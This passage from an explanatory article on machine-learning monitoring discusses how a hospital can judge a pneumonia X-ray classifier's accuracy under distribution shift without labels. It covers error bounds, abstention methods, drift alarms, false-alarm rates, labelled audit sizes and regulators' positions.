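disagreement of h and f on target ≤ source error of f + a small amount

In principle, B can check this without target labels. Whatever the true labels are, h's target error is at most its disagreement with f plus f's target error. With the best f, this bound is λ plus the small amount. The bound therefore holds under B's new definition of pneumonia, but its value still depends on λ.

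An adversary can make the assumption fail by choosing data that the model gets wrong. Marchant and colleagues built an attack that alters up to half of the target images, within a small limit per pixel, so that the classifier makes mistakes and the critic agrees with those mistakes. The attack then retrains the critic on altered images and repeats. With half of the images altered, their new loss always gave a larger discrepancy than the two older losses. That discrepancy may still be too small, though, and they cite these experiments as evidence that the bound's assumption can fail in practice.

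Someone can do the same by selecting genuine images. If the critic can't distinguish the selected errors from ordinary source images, it can't disagree on them without also disagreeing on the source. Neither the original study nor the two follow-ups tested the bound on subsets selected this way.

Labels from an earlier deployment can show whether the assumption held there. If the measured target error is lower than the source error plus the critic's discrepancy by at least

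√(2(n_S + n_T) ln(1/δ) / (n_S n_T))

then either the assumption was true or an event with probability at most δ has occurred. Rosenfeld and Garg set δ to one in a million and applied this to shifts with at least 500 target images. It confirmed the assumption for 56% of them with features and 26% with logits. The test left the other cases undecided, and a confirmed case doesn't guarantee the next one.

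### Guarantees from abstaining

When a critic disagrees with the classifier on many inputs, B can also withhold the predictions on those inputs. PQ learning, described in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), bases a guarantee on withholding predictions. P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution. Q can be any distribution, including one chosen by an adversary who knows P, the true labelling and the learning algorithm. The learner produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which it makes predictions, and it rejects all other inputs. With high probability, it misclassifies few of the inputs from Q that it accepts, and rejects few inputs from P.

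The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier h to the source labels. It then searches a fixed class for a classifier that, like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, agrees with h on the source but disagrees with it on the unlabelled target. It rejects the inputs on which the two differ, and repeats the search until no candidate disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the target. In the noiseless case, the theory assumes that the class contains the true labelling. The true labelling is then one of the candidates, so h can be wrong on at most about ε of the target inputs that Rejectron still accepts. Rosenfeld and Garg have to assume that the true labelling is no worse for h than their critic, but here this follows because the true labelling is in the class.

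But the learner may reject any number of target inputs. If all of B's patients differ from A's, it may reject all of their X-rays. B can count the rejections without labels. The error limit is a share of all target inputs, including the rejected ones, so if the limit is 5% and the learner accepts only a fifth of B's X-rays, up to a quarter of the accepted ones can be wrong.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks in practice. Large networks can fit almost any labelling, so for nearly every unfamiliar X-ray, some network agrees with h on the source and disagrees on that image. A complete search would therefore reject almost every unfamiliar X-ray, while ordinary training may miss some of these networks. B could search only linear critics on fixed features, but would then have to assume the true labelling is linear in those features.

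*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a learner that can refuse a whole dataset. The learner first tests the source and target data. If the data pass, it outputs a classifier with a proven upper bound on its target error; otherwise it gives no guarantee. The test must pass when source and target inputs have the same distribution, so the learner can't simply refuse every dataset.

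The paper gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces (classifiers with one linear boundary), intersections of halfspaces and decision trees. The algorithms require source inputs that are Gaussian or uniform over strings of +1 and −1. Chest X-rays follow neither distribution, and B's network belongs to none of these classes, so the algorithms can't certify it. Even where they apply, a refusal doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because the data can fail the test after a harmless shift.

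## Deciding whether to rely on an estimate when errors are costly

Every estimate and bound described so far depends on an assumption that hospital B can't fully check without labels. B therefore has to weigh the harm that would follow if the assumption were false against the cost of labeling some data.

### What to settle before looking at the estimate

B should write down the accuracy it needs, for which patients and by which measure, before it sees the estimate. Otherwise, it may be tempted to pick a requirement that the estimate already meets. The requirement depends on how the classifier will be used. A classifier that sends patients home without a radiologist's reading needs high sensitivity, while one that only sorts the radiologists' queue can be useful with much less.

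B next compares the cost of labelling with the cost of wrongly approving the classifier. Suppose that approving an inadequate classifier would cost B €500,000 in harm to patients, compensation and repeat readings, and that an expert label costs €50. Labelling 59 X-rays then costs €2,950, which is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a false approval by more than 0.6 percentage points. B can rarely put an exact price on the harm, but in medicine labelling is usually worth the cost.

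B should then ask which changes are possible:

- Does B have patients, scanners or wards that A didn't have?
- Could a feature that went with pneumonia at A, such as a printed mark, go with clear lungs at B?
- Do B's doctors define pneumonia as A's do?
- Does a filter, or a person, decide which X-rays reach the classifier?
- Does anyone gain if the estimate is too high?

Most of the answers come from staff and records rather than the images. If the answer to the last question is yes, B should sample the X-rays itself and should not approve the classifier based on any label-free estimate, because altered or hand-picked images can raise the estimates from all the common methods at once.

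### Ranking, alarm or approval

The same estimate can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

| Use | What has to be correct | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which batches to review first | The order of the batches | Radiologists look at a good batch before a bad one |
| Raising an alarm | The direction of a large change | An unnecessary audit, or a missed fall in accuracy |
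| Approving the classifier for use | The level of accuracy in every group that matters | Patients get wrong results that nobody checks |

Ranking batches needs the least accurate estimates, since an estimate that is 15 points too high on every batch still puts them in the right order. Ranking can also guide repairs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* estimates how much performance a team would recover by fixing each known data fault, so engineers can fix the most damaging one first.

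It is reasonable to raise an alarm when the estimate falls, because something about the inputs or outputs has changed. If the change turns out to be harmless, B has only paid for an audit. A sudden rise deserves the same attention, because strong adversarial attacks can make a failing classifier more confident.

A steady estimate can't justify approval in the same way, because B would also see one in many of the failures. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) shows the extreme case with 1.37 million loans from 11 years of Lending Club data. Solozobov left the applicants' features alone and changed only the relation between features and outcomes. The four monitors, which tracked the model's scores, input features, confidence and prediction entropy, did not change at all in any period. This was guaranteed because none of them uses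 the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check of that logic. He also compared every period with the same fixed starting point, and in later years ordinary drift alone pushed the combined warning score to its maximum, so it could no longer register further problems.

### Alarms that need no labels

Several recent methods test only whether performance has fallen, without estimating accuracy. They differ in their assumptions and in how often they miss a real drop.

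Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's error on each input. On labelled source data they choose a cut-off above which an input counts as a likely error, then track the share of such inputs as new data arrive. The reasoning is a subtraction:

true share of errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly

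Suppose the error model correctly flags 10% of A's images and wrongly flags another 2%, and the classifier's real error rate at A is 11%. If the error model later flags 25% of B's images, the classifier's error rate at B is at least 23%, provided that wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of all images. The method's main assumption is that wrong flags don't become more common. Under this assumption, the researchers prove a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring runs. The proof allows for sampling error, which this example ignores.

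The lower limit leaves out errors that the second model doesn't flag. If B's new errors all look easy, the flagged share stays at 12% and the lower limit stays at 10%, so no alarm is raised.

The experiments show how much this matters. On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The natural shifts came from US census data, where a model trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 was used on other states and years. There, only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the method detected just 48% of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the misses may have been small. (These results are for a more sensitive version that compares only the flagged errors.)

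These figures also mean that the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that accuracy has held up. Suppose accuracy has fallen at 20 of 100 hospitals, and an alarm catches 48% of those with almost no false alarms. About 90 hospitals then get no alarm, and accuracy has fallen at about 10 of them. The chance that accuracy has fallen is therefore still about 12% at a hospital with no alarm, compared with 20% across all the hospitals and nearly 100% at those with an alarm.

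*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which monitors disagreement between classifiers. The network's last layer has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, so one network can supply many slightly different classifiers. Before deployment, D3M repeatedly draws small samples of source inputs and records, for each sample, the highest rate at which any of these classifiers disagrees with the main prediction. In deployment, it computes the same maximum on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if that maximum exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values. This deployment step doesn't need the training data, which helps when privacy rules forbid sharing them.

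The theory behind D3M assumes that the labelling rule hasn't changed. Under that assumption, if accuracy falls, the true labelling is a classifier that does well on the source and disagrees with the deployed one more often on the target, so there is a rise in disagreement to detect. The converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, needs another condition. Let κ be a limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between source and target, and let ε be the source error. Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But the disagreement rate is the probability of a set of inputs, so it can't rise by more than κ. No real shift meets the condition, so whether an alarm means lower accuracy has to be judged from the experiments.

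The table shows the percentage of batches on which each method raised an alarm in three datasets where accuracy is known to fall. Each method allowed false alarms on 10% of unshifted batches. Detectron is the older critic-based alarm described earlier.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
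| Newer photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results on the heart records varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points when it had 50 patients. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where a model predicting deaths within 14 days had barely got worse. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it with growing shares of other age groups, D3M and all the rival methods detected the large falls in performance.

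### A test that starts from distrust

Alarms are based on the assumption that accuracy has held up unless the data suggest otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin m. It fits a logistic regression on labelled source data to predict, from twelve measures of the classifier's outputs, whether each prediction is right. It then compares the mean predicted correctness on the source with that on the target. The test returns "suitable" only if the data contradict the starting assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A false positive therefore means approving a classifier whose accuracy has fallen by more than m.

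This is the right form for an approval, but the quantity tested is still an estimate. If the regression overestimates accuracy on the target, so does the test. Pouget and colleagues show how to correct the margin:

corrected margin = m + overestimation on the source − overestimation on the target

If the margin is 5 points and the estimate is correct at A but 4 points too high at B, the estimated accuracy may fall by only 1 point. They state that nobody can guarantee a limit on false approvals without knowing the calibration error on the target. They suggest that the model's owner periodically collect a small labelled sample from a user to measure this error. But with 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, that measurement has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is more than the 5-point margin in this example.

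In their experiments they made no such correction and set m to zero, aiming for at most 5% false approvals. The measured rate on shifted data was 1.8% for satellite images and 3.1% for microscope images of cells, though the second figure is uncertain by almost 9 points. On the satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. That result covers about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments. However, these reuse 46 batches of test images and three trained models in different combinations, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would. Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift, average accuracy and users who supply representative data in good faith.

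### False alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one test becomes a nuisance when B tests every week. At 10% per batch, B should expect about five false alarms a year and has a 65% chance of at least one in the first ten weeks. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulates 30-day monitoring cycles and warns that engineers who get frequent alerts start to ignore them or switch them off. The population stability index (PSI), a popular measure that compares how often values fall into fixed bins, gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 inputs.

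The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in 30 daily tests to 5% means allowing each test a rate of only 0.17%. In the simulations, the correction substantially reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. The sequential method doesn't require setting the number of tests in advance, because its limit on false alarms covers the entire monitoring period.

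An alarm also helps only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. Nguyen and colleagues say that hospitals need clear guidelines for human intervention, and suggest that a committee periodically review the logged alerts. For B, the simplest rule is to carry out a labelled audit within a fixed number of days of every alarm, and to have radiologists read all X-rays until the result is in.

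### How many labels an audit needs

An audit measures accuracy directly. B draws X-rays at random from those the classifier will handle, has experts label them, and counts the classifier's errors. If the true accuracy is a, the probability of finding no errors in n X-rays is aⁿ. For an accuracy of 90% and 29 X-rays, that is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So if B finds no errors in 29 X-rays, it can reject an accuracy of 90% or lower at 95% confidence.

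The smallest sufficient n is ln(0.05)/ln(a), rounded up. The table also shows how many labels B needs if it tolerates one or two errors.

| Errors allowed | To support accuracy above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The number of labels needed doesn't depend on the size of the target dataset, so a hospital with a million X-rays needs no more labels than one with ten thousand.

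Failing such an audit doesn't prove that the classifier is inadequate. One with a true accuracy of 95% gets 29 out of 29 right only 23% of the time, so it usually fails the smallest audit for 90%. An audit that allows some errors needs more labels, but a good classifier is less likely to fail it. B must choose the row of the table before it starts. If it fails an audit of 29 and tries again with another 29, the chance that a classifier with 90% accuracy passes rises from 5% to 9%.

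The arithmetic also holds only if the sample is random and the labels are correct. B should sample one X-ray per patient, because several images of the same person tend to be right or wrong together. The experts should label the X-rays without seeing the classifier's predictions, which could sway them. At the highest requirement, the experts' mistakes matter too. If they mislabel 1% of X-rays, a perfect classifier will appear to make about three errors in 299.

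Only pneumonia cases count toward sensitivity. To support a sensitivity above 95%, B needs 59 confirmed cases, all of them detected. If 20% of its patients have pneumonia, B has to label about 295 random X-rays to find that many cases.

### Which inputs to label

Sending experts only the X-rays on which the classifier has low confidence or a second model disagrees finds many errors per label, and B should keep doing it for patient care. But the experts then never see the errors that make an accuracy estimate too high, which are those the classifier makes with high confidence and the second model also makes.

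In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, two models disagreed on 100, and both were wrong on another 50. Labelling all 100 disputed images finds none of those 50. A random sample of 59 from the 900 on which the models agree has a 97% chance of containing at least one of them. So B should reserve some of its labels for a random sample of confident, unanimous predictions.

Small groups need their own reserve. If 10% of patients are children, a random sample of 59 X-rays includes about six of them. Even if all six predictions are correct, they only support an accuracy above 61% for children. To support 95%, B needs X-rays from 59 children, all predicted correctly.

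When B samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight each group's result by that group's share of all patients to get the overall accuracy.

### From estimate to audit to decision

Suppose B wants the classifier to decide alone whenever its confidence is high and a second model agrees. Radiologists will read all other X-rays. B requires accuracy above 95% on the X-rays the classifier decides, separately for adults and children, and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving the classifier for either group.

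Over three months, B receives 6,000 X-rays. Staff confirm that B's doctors define pneumonia as A's do and that B collected the images itself. The ATC estimate for all adults is 94%, the same as in the previous quarter. For the adults the classifier would decide alone, ATC gives 100%, but this figure is uninformative because those cases were already filtered by confidence. For the children it would decide alone, the classifier's mean confidence is 97%, which B ignores because A treated no children.

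None of this is conclusive, so B audits. Because it is testing two groups, it allows each a 2.5% chance of false approval, which raises the smallest audit for 95% accuracy from 59 labels to 72. For the adults it chooses a larger audit of 142 labels with up to two errors, because a classifier with 99% accuracy would pass it 83% of the time but would pass the 72-label audit only 49% of the time.

| X-rays | Number | Labels | Errors allowed | Errors found | Decision |
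|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, confident and unanimous | 4,500 | 142 | 2 | 1 | Classifier decides |
| Children, confident and unanimous | 400 | 72 | 0 | 9 | Radiologists read all |
| Low confidence or disputed | 1,100 | – | – | – | Radiologists read all |

Based on the nine errors, accuracy for these children is about 87%, 10 points below the mean confidence. A single audit of all 4,900 confident X-rays could have missed this low accuracy. If the true error rates are 1% for adults and 12.5% for children, the combined accuracy is 98%, well above the requirement.

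The approval covers only adults and lasts only while conditions stay the same. A new scanner, a software update, a change in the definition of pneumonia or an alarm from the estimator suspends it until B has done another audit. Each week, B also labels twelve random adult X-rays from those the classifier decides, which gives 144 in twelve weeks, enough to repeat the audit every quarter. These weekly checks also provide early warning of a drop in accuracy. If accuracy fell to 85%, a week's twelve X-rays would include at least one classifier error 86% of the time, compared with 11% at 99% accuracy.

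### What regulators have asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks in its *Request for Public Comment* how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. The document mentions strategies for managing drift, "such as detecting changes in input and output", which a hospital can do without labels. But it is "not intended to communicate the FDA's proposed (or final) regulatory expectations", so no one can cite it as FDA acceptance or rejection of label-free estimates.

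On September 30, 2025, the FDA requested public comment on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices in real-world use, and it suggested that ongoing, systematic monitoring is becoming more relevant for them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Another law firm's summary, Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, lists human expert review among the methods on which the FDA wants comments. Expert review produces labels, so the FDA is asking about labeled evidence as well as ongoing monitoring.

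In finance, Solozobov reads the US banking guidance SR 11-7 as requiring banks to compare model outputs with actual outcomes. A label-free estimate contains no outcomes, so on this reading it can't replace the comparison, though banks may be able to use it until the outcomes arrive. He adds that neither SR 11-7 nor the EU AI Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems specify how to monitor a model while labels are missing.

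### When labels are slow or unobtainable

B can get a label whenever a radiologist has ten minutes, but a bank has to wait to find out whether a loan is repaid. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, and says that suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. Choosing a random sample to label doesn't help if the outcomes don't exist yet. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry writing, counts 15 sources that report missing labels as a problem and only 8 that address it.

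The case for using estimates is strongest when the realistic alternative is not measuring accuracy at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* observes that engineers without labels fall back on measures of feature drift, which correlate only weakly with lost performance. An estimate is at least intended to track performance itself. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* proposes using estimates to decide when to retrain a radar detector, because confirming what caused an echo can require other sensors and later analysis. Retraining too often wastes resources and can add errors, so even imperfect estimates may be a better guide than a fixed schedule. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues make a similar case for MRI, where a local hospital may use different scanner settings and have no expert available to annotate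 images.

These defenders attach conditions, such as the limits that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues set on the use of their tool. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tested an estimator for a streaming service that assumed any change in the data came from a recording fault. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 when there was such a fault, but by 0.41 when users' behaviour had changed instead. The paper therefore recommends that engineers record what happens at each step of the data pipeline, so that they know which kind of change has occurred before they choose an estimator.

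Late labels can still test the estimator. When a quarter's loans mature, the bank can compare its earlier accuracy estimate with the observed accuracy. The arithmetic from the X-ray audit also applies here. After eleven quarters without a serious overestimate, the bank can conclude only that fewer than about 24% of such quarters would produce one, and only if the quarters are independent and the next one resembles them. Until a quarter's outcomes arrive, the bank can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by approving smaller loans or having staff review more of the model's decisions.
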